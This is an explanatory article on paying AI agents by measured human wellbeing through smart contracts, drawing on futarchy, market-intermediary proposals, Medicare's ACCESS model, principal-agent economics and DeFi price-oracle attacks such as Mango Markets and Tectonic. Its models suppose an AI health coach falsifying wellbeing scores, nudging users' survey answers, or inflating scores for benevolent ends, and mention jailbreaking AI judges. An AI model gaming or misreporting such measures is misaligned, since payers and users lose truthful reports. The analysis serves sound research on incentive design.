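# Manipulation of the measurement when AI agents are paid for human wellbeing

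## What would it mean to pay an AI agent for human wellbeing?

Outcome-based payment means paying for a measured result rather than for hours worked or services delivered. Several recent proposals would apply it to AI. A company that supplies an AI assistant, or an AI agent acting on its own account, would earn more when measurements show that the people it serves are better off. In some versions, a computer program would hold the money and release it automatically.

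Paying an AI agent for human wellbeing is appealing because an assistant that earns by subscription or by time spent has a reason to keep people using it, whether or not it helps them. In practice, though, the payment is for a measurement of wellbeing, which can rise even when people are no better off. Raising the measurement without improving wellbeing is falsification, and anyone who can do it can get paid without helping anybody.

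No known automatic contract pays autonomous AI agents for human wellbeing, so the evidence on how one would fare comes from analogous cases. These include attacks on the price data used in automated lending, disputed payouts in prediction markets (where people bet on events), studies of how AI agents treat the scores that decide their success, and programmes that paid people for health, learning or clean air.

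### Smart contracts, oracles and the measurement chain

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, holds money, and pays it out automatically when its conditions are met. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, with no single owner. Each computer runs the program, and all of them must get the same result, or they would no longer agree on who owns what.

This is why a smart contract cannot fetch data from outside the ledger. If it fetched a web page, one computer might load the page just before a correction and another just after, and their copies of the ledger would no longer match. So before the contract can act on a temperature, a share price or a patient's blood pressure, someone has to record the figure on the ledger.

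The service or procedure that supplies such a fact is called an oracle, and the stream of values it delivers is a data feed. Once the figure is on the ledger, the contract's code treats it as true. Nobody checks whether it looks odd, and the payment goes through immediately unless the programmers built in a delay or a right of appeal.

Suppose an AI health coach has 1,000 users, and each of them answers one question a week: how satisfied are you with your life, from 0 to 10? The average at the start is 6.0. A smart contract pays the coach's operator $50 per user for every point by which the average has risen after six months. If it reaches 6.4, the payment is 0.4 × $50 × 1,000, or $20,000. Five steps lie between the users' lives and that sum, and together they form the measurement chain:

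1. The person measured: a user whose life is going better or worse, partly because of the coach.
2. The instrument: the weekly question, and the app that puts it.
3. The reporter: whoever passes the answers on, which might be the coach's operator or an outside survey firm.
4. The method of combining or judging reports: here an average, with some rule for people who stop answering.
5. The payment rule: $50 per user per point.

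Only the payment rule has to be in the smart contract. The oracle handles the reporting and usually the combining, and all earlier steps happen in the outside world. A spurious gain of 0.4 points costs the payer $20,000 whichever step introduces it. The blockchain's security does not prevent this, because the ledger accurately records a number that was already wrong.

The coach also has access that a trader in a financial market lacks, because it talks every week to the people whose answers set its operator's income. Those conversations may help somebody sleep better, and they may also shift how that person answers a survey question, but the two effects look the same in the ledger.

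### Futarchy, the forerunner

The idea of basing payments on a measure of welfare predates AI agents. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which elected representatives would define a number for national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that number. Hanson meant it as a remedy for democracies that adopt policies informed people already know to be bad.

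Traders bet on a welfare measure, W, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a proposed policy N, they trade an asset that pays W dollars if N becomes law, and they price it in units of a second asset that pays one dollar if N becomes law. Neither asset pays anything if N fails, so traders need only consider futures in which N passes. The price then estimates the expected value of W given N, written E[W|N]. Another market estimates E[W|Q], the expected welfare under the status quo. If E[W|N] is clearly higher, N becomes law. Later the officials announce W and the assets pay out. Hanson's illustration uses shares in a stock index fund instead of dollars, so if measured welfare is 0.127, each welfare asset pays 0.127 of a share.

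Hanson calls the measure GDP+. Its simplest form is a discounted average of the square root of GDP over the indefinite future, and fuller forms could include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto for the scheme, Hanson suggests that plain GDP may be good enough to begin with. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, he describes a variant much closer to the health coach, which he credits to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Each citizen would rate once a year how well life had gone, using a number between 0 and 1, and the sum of the ratings would be the national welfare measure.

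Hanson considered price manipulation early on. In one scenario in the paper, a company's chief executive must leave if market prices imply that the shares would do better without them. The executive might trade to bias the price, so the company's charter requires the executive to make such trades under their own name, which lets outsiders correct for them.

Hanson has published less about manipulation of the measure. In a 2005 blog post, *Questions about Futarchy*, the statistician Andrew Gelman raised a problem for futarchy. A commenter, evidently Hanson, conceded that happiness surveys could suffer from it. The commenter described GDP as just a place to start and said that improving the measure would be the elected representatives' only job. That would make politicians responsible for the integrity of the measure, even though they have their own reasons to want it high.

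Futarchy also differs from the health coach in what it pays for. Speculators earn money by predicting W, which hardly any of them can influence, so random error in the measure does them little harm over many bets. The coach's operator earns money by producing the measured result. Futarchy is therefore a precedent for the form of the coach's payment arrangement, but a poor guide to behaviour under it.

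### Market intermediaries

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, has proposed paying the producers. *Market Intermediaries* (Klingefjord and Edelman, 2025) argues that contracts seldom refer to what buyers want. Suppliers charge by the hour or by subscription because those are easy to count, while "human flourishing" is hard to specify and verify. Suppliers also run the dashboards that define success. Millions of separate customers cannot negotiate better terms, and one person's flourishing depends on friends and neighbours whom an individual contract leaves out.

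Klingefjord and Edelman's remedy is an AI agent that contracts on behalf of many users. It finds out which outcomes they value, bundles them into a deal large enough to interest a big provider, and pays the provider according to how much good it did by the users' own standards. Such contracts already exist where the outcome is easy to quantify and check and neither side has a decisive advantage in information. For example, airlines pay for maintenance based on the aircraft's availability to fly. Klingefjord and Edelman expect powerful AI to create those conditions elsewhere, because it can interview many people. Their examples of suppliers that might work under such terms include AI assistants.

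They explain the machinery through car repair, a trade in which the garage knows far more than the customer. It has five components:

- The Assessor learns what each customer wants (a car that lasts, say, more than one that looks good) and checks through interviews or performance data whether the garage delivered it.
- The Bundler groups customers with similar needs and finds suitable garages.
- The Contract Builder sets a floor price and a ceiling price, with the outcome deciding where between them the payment falls. A confident garage offers a wide spread and a cautious one a narrow band.
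- The Central Mechanism allocates bundles of customers to garages according to their bids, their confidence and their past performance.
- Working Capital Financing tides garages over until the outcome is known.

Nearly the whole measurement chain is inside the Assessor. Klingefjord and Edelman warn that garages might bribe customers to leave false reviews there, and that customers may also be tempted to misreport. They write that an intermediary can run neutral dashboards that resist both problems, but they don't explain how. Their safeguards concern the intermediary's own honesty. It would be an audited non-profit with transparent assessments, and it would compete with others of its kind. Even an honest intermediary could still accept a false answer from a bribed customer.

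A wide spread between the floor and ceiling prices is meant to signal confidence, but it also increases how much a garage gains by turning a bad report into a good one. Good reports also count as past performance, so they bring in the next bundle of customers.

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned to test the idea on 200 people, though the plan changed several times. In an application on the funding site Manifund, the institute asked for $185,000 to build an AI coordinator, run it with groups of 12 to 20, and then give it $20,000 to spend on behalf of the 200 participants. It would compare this with their ordinary consumer spending. The application also listed ways the project could mislead. One was that a pool of 200 would not include "bad actors, system-gamers, arbitrageurs", so the trial might look like a success even if the model would fail at the scale where it mattered. The project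 found funders, and the institute reported that work was well underway.

The June 2025 post set the 200-person test for that summer. *LLM Market Intermediaries*, an undated funding request that refers back to the post, put the test in the autumn. Under its plan, each participant would have a $100 budget, and event organisers would receive money from it only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience. A control group would spend its own money in the usual way. But in August 2025 Klingefjord and Edelman were still recruiting early testers for an app that suggests activities to friends, and they planned to add contracts once the app worked well (*Looking for testers for a Social App*). As of April 2026, the posts on the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter page included no results from the test.

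The best-developed proposal of this kind has no published trial. Even a good result would have been weak evidence about falsification, because the stakes were $100 per person, the trial was short, and the institute itself said the people most likely to cheat would have been missing.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) made the proposal part of a wider research programme on fitting both AI systems and institutions to what people value. The intermediary again pays suppliers by their measured contribution to customers' flourishing, so an AI assistant company would earn more when its users' lives go well. The paper adds a theory of what to measure. Clicks and purchases mix a person's values with habit, addiction and social pressure, and free text allows people to answer with slogans. The paper instead proposes "thick models of value", which are structured records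 of the considerations a person attends to in meaningful choices. An AI interviewer would draw out these considerations by asking about the person's reasons.

That could make the instrument better at distinguishing a value from a craving. It is unclear whether it would still be reliable when someone is paid to change the reading. Edelman and colleagues list this among their open questions, asking which assessment frameworks could measure things like social connection "while resisting manipulation". Their criticism of free-text methods shows how hard this is. They observe that when a person states their wishes through a long dialogue with an AI system, it is difficult to separate what the person would have said unprompted from what the system suggested and the person accepted. A health coach that talks with its users every week raises the same problem.

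In a 2025 interview, available as a rough transcript in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman described AI agents that would negotiate rentals for landlords and renters. The host, Jim Rutt, who had worked on consumer online services since the early 1980s, objected that a renter's agent would lie to get the renter accepted, and that any such system has to withstand people who exploit it in bad faith. Edelman agreed that reputation systems and networks of vouching were necessary, but said that many others were already working on them and that the institute preferred neglected problems. He later outlined a deal, which Rutt liked, in which 10,000 users of Anthropic's assistant Claude would band together and pay the company according to their learning or personal growth. They would pay more than the usual price if a third-party assessor found good outcomes and less if it did not.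 Leaving the problem of bad faith to others is a reasonable way to choose research topics. But if the same division of labour applies to market intermediaries, the security of the measurement depends on work done elsewhere, much of it for commerce, which needs to verify identities or deliveries and hardly ever states of mind.

### An AI judge as the oracle

Market intermediaries don't need a blockchain. The link to smart contracts comes from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. They are concerned about a future in which many AI agents trade tasks and together become capable of things that none could do alone. They propose governing those agents partly through the rules of the market.

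One of the rules is payment by smart contract. The contract would encode the price of a task and its constraints, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on using certain data. If verification failed, the contract would withhold payment and alert the overseers. A program can check simple tasks. For complex ones, Tomašev and colleagues write, a smart contract needs an oracle that can assess quality. They suggest an AI judge, a model that receives the finished work and the contract's constraints and returns a pass or fail verdict. The contract then acts on that verdict.

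Tomašev and colleagues pair this with a bond, money that an agent must deposit before accepting a high-stakes task. The agent forfeits the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Payment and penalty would thus both depend on an AI system's verdict. In a footnote, they acknowledge that this raises further security questions. The AI judges would need protection against manipulation and jailbreaks (inputs crafted to make a model disregard its rules), and independent bodies would have to supply the judges and test them strictly.

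Their paper is about tasks, and its scheme does not pay for wellbeing. A judge of a finished task can often inspect the work itself, such as a piece of code or a translated document. If the scheme were extended to the health coach, the judge would have only survey answers, interview transcripts and perhaps readings from a wristwatch, all of which come through the earlier steps of the chain. Even an incorruptible judge returns the wrong verdict if the transcript it reads is corrupted. The AI judge would take over combining and judging the reports, but it would leave the person, the instrument and the reporter as open to manipulation as before.

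### The nearest thing in operation: Medicare's ACCESS model

The closest arrangement outside the proposals is ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), a ten-year test in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. It pays for technology-supported care by measured results on a large scale, though it uses no blockchain and pays no AI agents. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, complained in a December 2025 blog post that payment had not kept pace with such care. ACCESS is its response, scheduled to begin on 5 July 2026. PHTI's *CMS's ACCESS Model in Context* (2026), a policy brief from an institute that evaluates health technology, describes the programme as traditional Medicare's entry as a major purchaser of technology-supported care paid for by results.

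Participating organisations receive recurring payments for managing a patient's condition, and the full amount depends on results. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* sets out four tracks:

| Track | Who qualifies | Measures tied to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or with at least two of: abnormal blood lipids, excess weight of a specified kind, prediabetes | Control of, or a minimum improvement in, blood pressure, lipids, weight and HbA1c (a blood-sugar test) |
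| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or disease of the arteries | The same four measures, plus submission of kidney test results for some patients |
| Musculoskeletal | People with pain in muscles, bones or joints for more than three months | A minimum improvement in pain intensity, interference and function, on a questionnaire |
| Behavioural health | People with depression or anxiety | A minimum improvement in symptoms on a questionnaire, plus submission of a second questionnaire on overall function |

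A typical target is to lower blood pressure by 10 mmHg, or to a level that clinical guidelines recommend. CMS calculates the share of an organisation's patients who meet their targets and compares it with a minimum that rises each year the organisation participates.

The organisations take each patient's baseline measurement themselves and send the required measures to CMS through a data connection that the agency hosts. Payment can depend on improvement, so the first reading matters as much as the last, and the organisation being paid supplies both. A laboratory value such as HbA1c also leaves a record with somebody else, but the depression and anxiety scores come from the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, short questionnaires on which patients rate their own symptoms.

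The behavioural health track is therefore nearly the same as the health coach. Software may deliver much of the care, the patient fills in a form about how life has felt lately, and the organisation that gets paid reports the score. But ACCESS also has people and institutions overseeing the process. Participating organisations must be enrolled in Medicare, name a physician who answers for quality and compliance, and cooperate with CMS's integrity checks. CMS can remove those that fail to meet standards. It also plans to publish each participant's outcomes, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and may randomly assign a small share of applicants to a control group, which helps it judge whether the programme as a whole improves health. A smart contract for the same service would have none of these checks unless its designers added them.

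## Why does paying on a measured number reward changing the number?

People tend to pay for results when they cannot see effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives the example of an employer who cannot tell whether a gold prospector is working hard or idling, and sees only whether the find is worth $2,000 or $500. Compared with idling, hard work is as unpleasant to the prospector as losing $10. Under a fixed wage the prospector idles, because hard work brings no extra pay. A $100 bonus paid only for the $2,000 find is enough to make hard work worthwhile.

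The bonus works because the employer receives the gold. Suppose instead that the employer sees only a laboratory report on a rock sample, and the prospector can sprinkle gold dust on the sample for $5. The $100 now rewards sprinkling, which is cheaper than digging. Anyone who pays for human wellbeing is in the same position, because they can't receive another person's satisfaction with life and have to rely on a measurement of it.

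In economics, a principal pays an agent to do work. The agent can be a person, a company or a program. Economists study two different problems with this arrangement. The agent may neglect whatever the contract leaves out, or it may falsify the measurements that determine its pay.

### Neglecting what the contract leaves out

In the 1980s, critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argued that teachers would stop teaching creative thinking and drill the tested skills. They thought a fixed salary would be better. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even when the test accurately measures the skills it covers.

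In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value of a little more effort on each, and let d be the effort on thinking skills that the teacher gives up for each extra unit spent on basic skills. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per measured unit is B₁ − dB₂, the value of the tested work minus the value of the untested work it displaces. If both kinds of effort are worth the same and each extra unit of one displaces a unit of the other, the best bonus is zero. If teaching basic skills makes teaching thinking skills easier, d is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

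In a second example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these qualities. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's effort into punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this kind is a flat fee. Their proof assumes that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. This assumption matters for AI agents too, because an agent that does only what increases its pay would do no work for a flat fee.

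George Baker reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions in his 1992 model of performance measurement. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent knows more than the principal about the circumstances in which it acts, and the measure gives the wrong weight to what it does in some of them. For instance, a health coach may know that a conversation on Friday evening would raise the weekly score, while one on Tuesday would do more good. The principal cannot tell the two situations apart, so it does best to weaken the incentive.

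*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes economists' standard solution for agents who don't mind risk, which is to sell them the business. The agent pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns, so it has every reason to act well. This fails when nobody can observe the returns well enough to hand them over, and a coach's operator cannot own the users' happiness.

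*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the work of Holmstrom, Milgrom and Baker to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. It points out that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent in AI. On a public blockchain, an agent could read the exact payment rule.

Neglecting unmeasured work is different from falsifying the measure. A teacher who drills pupils for a test improves the skills it covers, while a teacher who hands out the answers improves nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom address falsification in a footnote. They write that if the agent can manipulate the measure and wastes resources doing so, the best incentive balances that waste against the real work the incentive encourages.

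### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Two well-known sayings cover both neglect and falsification, and people often quote them as if they proved more than they do.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, coined Goodhart's law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. The law is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Central banks had begun to steer inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each country had picked the monetary measure with the most stable past relationship to national income. Those relationships then broke down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. In an encyclopedia entry that a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

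Goodhart's law is that a relationship between two quantities, such as money and inflation, tends to break down when people use it for control. This can happen without anybody cheating. Marilyn Strathern's more familiar version, from 1997, is much more sweeping: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version gives the size of the damage, which someone deciding whether to sign a contract needs to know.

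The psychologist Donald Campbell stated the second law in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. Campbell applied the law to "at least" the United States and admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal.

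One of Campbell's examples compares votes with the census in Chicago. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used census figures for political decisions. So a measure's good record from years when nothing depended on it is weak evidence that it will stay accurate once payments depend on it. This applies to life-satisfaction surveys, whose record comes mostly from research. Campbell predicted that if officials judged local services by opinion surveys, organisers would campaign to get residents to answer in a particular way.

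He expected surveys to remain useful with safeguards. He also named the census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that seemed relatively immune to manipulation, and recommended studying why.

### The best rate of pay when the agent can falsify

We can calculate the damage with a simple model of the health coach. In this model, e is the real gain in users' wellbeing and z is the falsified gain, so the measured gain is e + z. The contract pays the operator b for each measured point. The real gain costs the operator e²/(2k) to produce, and the falsified gain costs z²/(2h). Helping people is easier when k is larger, and faking is easier when h is larger. Because the costs rise with the square of each gain, each further point costs more than the one before.

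The operator chooses e and z to maximise

b(e + z) − e²/2k − z²/2h.

One more point of real gain costs e/k, so it is worth producing until e/k equals b. That gives e = bk. The same reasoning gives z = bh. The falsified share of the measured gain is then

z/(e + z) = h/(k + h),

and b has dropped out. Paying less reduces falsification, but it reduces real help in the same proportion.

If faking is as easy as helping (h = k), half of the coach's 0.4-point rise is false, so $10,000 of the $20,000 payment is for improvement that didn't happen. Halving the rate of pay would halve the rise to 0.2 points, but half of that would still be false.

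Now suppose that a real point is worth V and a falsified point is worth nothing. The payment itself only moves money between the payer and the operator, so their total benefit is the value of the real gain minus the two costs:

Ve − e²/2k − z²/2h = Vbk − b²(k + h)/2.

The total benefit is largest when b = Vk/(k + h), where it equals V²k²/(2(k + h)). In the table, V and k are 1 and falsification becomes progressively easier. The last column gives the total benefit if the payer ignores falsification and offers the full value of a real point, b = 1.

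| Ease of faking, h | Best rate, b | Real gain | Falsified gain | Measured gain | Total benefit | Total benefit at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.05 | −4 |

When faking is nine times as easy as helping, the best contract pays a tenth of a real point's worth for each measured point, and it delivers a tenth of the benefit of a contract with an honest coach. A payer who ignores the faking does far worse than one who offers no bonus. At the best rate, the measured gain always equals Vk, which is 1 in every row. A payer who sees only the measured gain therefore could not tell an honest coach from one whose gains are 90 per cent false.

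The falsified share depends on how easy faking is relative to helping. If a better AI model made the coach ten times as good at both, the share would stay the same and the total benefit would be ten times as large. The contract gets worse when the coach's ability to fake the score grows faster than its ability to help.

Random error leads to the same formula. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, the principal lowers the rate because a noisy measure makes the agent's income risky and the agent wants compensation for that. Their expression for the best rate matches the one above if h stands for the agent's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the error. In practice, though, surveying more users averages out random error but does not reduce falsification that pushes every answer upwards.

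### Where the model is too simple

The falsified share is constant partly because nobody checks anything in this model and the first faked point costs almost nothing. If every faked point carried an extra cost of 0.4, perhaps because somebody might catch it and impose a penalty, then a pay rate of 0.4 with h = 9 would bring no falsification. The real gain would be 0.4 and the total benefit 0.32, more than six times the 0.05 in the table. Low pay can therefore prevent falsification if the first faked point costs something.

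Software that finds a way to raise one user's answer may be able to repeat it with the next thousand users at almost no extra cost. The squared cost term, which assumes that each additional bit of faking costs more than the last, would then be too optimistic.

The model also leaves out reputation. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) analysed how repeat business can enforce a promise without a court. A seller keeps its word as long as the profit from future sales exceeds the gain from breaking it. This requires customers to find out when a seller has broken its word. The buyer of a bad washing machine finds out, but the payer in a wellbeing contract may see only an excellent score. Reputation can even favour the cheat. At the rate of 0.1 in the table's last row, an operator that refused to falsify would report a gain of 0.1, while its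 dishonest competitor would report a gain of 1. Under Klingefjord and Edelman's market intermediaries, the dishonest operator would probably get the next batch of customers.

Employers often add their own judgement to the numbers. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) studied such arrangements in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. The weakness of these arrangements is that the employer may go back on a bonus that depends on its own opinion. A valuable continuing relationship restrains the employer, and better objective measures can make the relationship more valuable, so in some circumstances the best contract relies more on judgement when those measures improve. A smart contract prevents the payer from going back on the deal, but it also removes the payer's judgement.

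Finally, the table treats h as known and the same for everyone. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents who differ in their ability to game a measure. A designer sees a figure x for each agent and wants to assign a reward that matches the agent's true quality, η. The reward rises by β for each unit of x. Agents respond by inflating the figure, so that x = η + mβγ, where γ is the agent's gaming ability and m is how easy the data are to manipulate in general. If every agent had the same γ, the designer could subtract the inflation. When γ varies, a high figure may reflect quality or skill at gaming, and the two become harder to separate as the designer raises β.

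Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A naive designer sets β = 1. A designer who keeps re-estimating the relationship as behaviour changes settles at about 0.68. The best choice is about 0.59, which means deliberately giving the data less weight than they seem to justify. With any average bias removed, their loss formula gives an error of 1 for the naive rule, 0.32 for the second and 0.29 for the third. Ignoring the data altogether also gives an error of 1, so in this case it is as bad as the naive rule.

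The designer has to resist raising the weight once agents are gaming less. The new data would justify a weight of about 0.74, but raising it would bring the gaming back. A smart contract can prevent this if nobody can change its payment rule.

### Would an agent that cares about people cheat?

All of these models assume an agent that cares about its pay, but an AI system might not. If its developers succeeded in making it care about the people it serves, it would help them without a bonus and have no reason to falsify its score. On this view, good training should remove the problem that the contract solves.

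Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when a principal and an agent share an objective, the best outcome needs no incentive pay. So a payer who knew that an agent cared about its users would do well to offer a flat fee. Proposals to pay for wellbeing exist largely because payers do not know whether the AI, or the company that runs it, cares about users.

Caring about people gives an agent another reason to help them but does not weaken its reason to falsify the measurement. Suppose the agent values each real point of wellbeing at a, in addition to its pay. It now chooses e = k(a + b), so it helps more than before, but it still chooses z = bh, so it falsifies just as much. It stops falsifying only if it has no use for money or objects to falsification itself, and that objection comes from honesty, not kindness. For example, a coach that cares a great deal about its users might cheat the payer by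 inflating its scores to fund free sessions for people who cannot afford them.

With V = k = 1, h = 9 and a = 0.5, an agent that half shares the payer's aim produces a total benefit of 0.375 with no bonus. The best bonus, 0.05 per point, raises the benefit to only about 0.388, and 45 per cent of the measured gain is then false. When falsification is this easy, nearly all the benefit comes from the agent's concern for people.

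Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the general form of this objection, which is that a human worker arrives with interests of their own, whereas an AI agent and its designer in principle share a goal that the designer set. They answer that the agent acts on the reward function it was given, which may differ from what the designer wanted. When the two differ, the agent and the designer each do well by their own standard at the other's expense, even if the AI is far from able to rewrite its own goals. They regard errors in the reward function as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts between people are incomplete. Nobody can foresee every circumstance or describe everything they value in a form that others can verify.

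Some researchers try to avoid a fixed reward function by using assistance games, in which the AI's success depends on what the person really wants, which the AI has to learn. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that this can remove the incentive to deceive, because a false reading does not increase the person's true reward. But a payment contract cannot use that true reward, so if the operator trains or selects its agents by what they earn, the measured score becomes the goal again.

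Even if an AI coach would never lie, the measurement still depends on its operator being honest, and on users answering honestly when they may want to do the coach a favour.

### Accepting some falsification

A contract can be worthwhile even if it leads to some falsification. In the table, the total benefit at the best rate is positive even when nine tenths of the measured gain is false, although that benefit is only 0.05 and paying for the survey would quickly use it up.

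More general models lead to the same conclusion. *Optimal contracts under costly state falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers two parties who share a risk, one of whom has an uncertain income and can misrepresent it at a cost. Ruling out all falsification restricts the contract. For a broad class of costs, the best falsification-proof contract pays a fixed amount over the lowest incomes and an amount that rises less than one for one over higher incomes. The best contract overall may allow some falsification in return for better terms, though the paper also identifies conditions under which the falsification-proof contract is best.

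In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta found something similar for tests used to approve or reject candidates. When candidates vary widely in quality and can secretly falsify what goes into the test, the best test for the decision-maker involves falsification, which may burden the candidates heavily. Perez-Richet and Skreta warn that such a test may harm society even though the decision-maker prefers it.

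That warning matters more for wellbeing than for most things people buy. In the table, a falsified point only wastes the operator's resources, but a coach that talks a depressed user into reporting a good week may also delay treatment. If each falsified point does harm worth D, a bonus is worthwhile only when Vk is greater than Dh. When faking is nine times as easy as helping, the best bonus is zero if a false point does at least a ninth as much harm as a real point does good.

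## How have attackers corrupted the prices that smart contracts rely on?

Decentralised finance (DeFi), in which smart contracts run lending, trading and similar services, provides the fullest record of what happens when money depends on a data feed. The sums are large, and the public ledger often shows how much an attacker put in and took out.

### How a reported price becomes a loan

Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) explains that a DeFi lending service works much like a pawnshop. Some users deposit assets in a common pool, and others borrow from it after pledging an asset of their own as collateral. Anyone can use such a service, and the main risk is that the collateral falls below a minimum value, at which point the contract sells it (Gogol, Killer and colleagues, *SoK*, 2024). The contract does not identify the borrower, so the collateral is usually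 the lenders' only protection.

The most that a user can borrow is

number of tokens pledged × reported price × collateral factor,

where the collateral factor is a fraction that the service sets for each asset. Suppose a user pledges tokens that are really worth $10,000, and the factor is 20 per cent. The table shows what happens as the reported price moves away from the true one.

| Reported price ÷ true price | Reported value of collateral | Borrowing limit | Gain from borrowing the limit and never repaying |
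|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2,000 | −$8,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $190,000 |

With an honest price, a borrower who disappears loses $8,000, so people repay. Once the feed reports more than five times the true price, disappearing is profitable. In general, a borrower who disappears breaks even when the reported price equals the true price divided by the collateral factor, so a service that lends 80 per cent of the reported value is exposed once the price is more than 25 per cent too high. Above that point, only the amount of money in the pool limits how much an attacker can take.

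An attacker can therefore expect to profit when sR > C, where R is the amount the contract releases because of the manipulated price, s is the share of R the attacker expects to keep, and C is the cost of moving or forging the price. This cost includes any collateral the attacker abandons, losses on trades made to move the price, and the effort of breaking into a system. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) gives a version of this condition for lending. Attackers can borrow the money they need, including through flash loans, which are unsecured and last only for a single transaction.

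In the earlier model of the health coach, each faked point cost more than the one before, which limited how much faking was worthwhile. A false price may or may not have a similar limit, depending on which part of the measurement chain the attacker corrupts.

### Moving a thin market

A thin market has so little trading that a modest purchase moves the price a long way. A price feed that accurately reports such a market passes the distorted price to every contract that reads it.

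The best-known case is Mango Markets, a DeFi trading and lending service. In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, traded with himself to inflate the price of the service's token, MNGO. He then borrowed about $110 million of other users' assets against contracts that tracked that price. He returned about $67 million of it, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Eisenberg openly described what he had done as a successful and legal trading strategy.

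A jury disagreed in 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three verdicts and acquitted him of wire fraud. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains the judge's reasoning on that charge. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button obliged anybody to repay. The platform also valued the collateral automatically, so in the judge's view Eisenberg had not made a false statement to it.

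The court threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place. TRM Labs reports that the judge still thought there was enough evidence of a manipulative device. The law firm WilmerHale emphasizes this part of the ruling in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). What Mango's software allowed was relevant to Eisenberg's conduct on Mango, but it did not excuse moving the price of MNGO on other exchanges. The court judged that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

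Prosecutors have appealed against the acquittal. In their brief, filed on 22 December 2025, they argue that "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts in good health until they had repaid. They also compare Mango's code to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could pause the platform and did. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Defence lawyers in another case, over a $25 million scheme that exploited crypto trading bots, have relied on Eisenberg's acquittal, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*.

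This is one trial judge's view and it may not stand, but it shows a risk in relying on a smart contract as the whole agreement. If the health coach's operator had never promised in writing not to interfere with users' answers, a court might find no promise to enforce. The surviving argument against Eisenberg would not help much, because it rests on laws that protect market prices, and a satisfaction survey isn't a market.

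Tectonic was a more extreme case. It was the largest lending service on Cronos, a blockchain associated with the exchange Crypto.com. Since February 2022 it had accepted its own token, TONIC, as collateral for loans of up to 20 per cent of the token's value. TRM Labs calculates that people traded only $305,931 of TONIC in the week before the attack. On 30 August 2026 an attacker drove up the token's price and, about ten minutes later, borrowed $120.4 million from nine pools, nearly 400 times that week's trading. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) takes the loan figure from Cronos's own post-mortem.

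Early reports, including TRM's, put the loss at about $75 million. Bitquery, which sells access to blockchain records, explains the gap by noting that most counts included only the $75.7 million that went to a single wallet.

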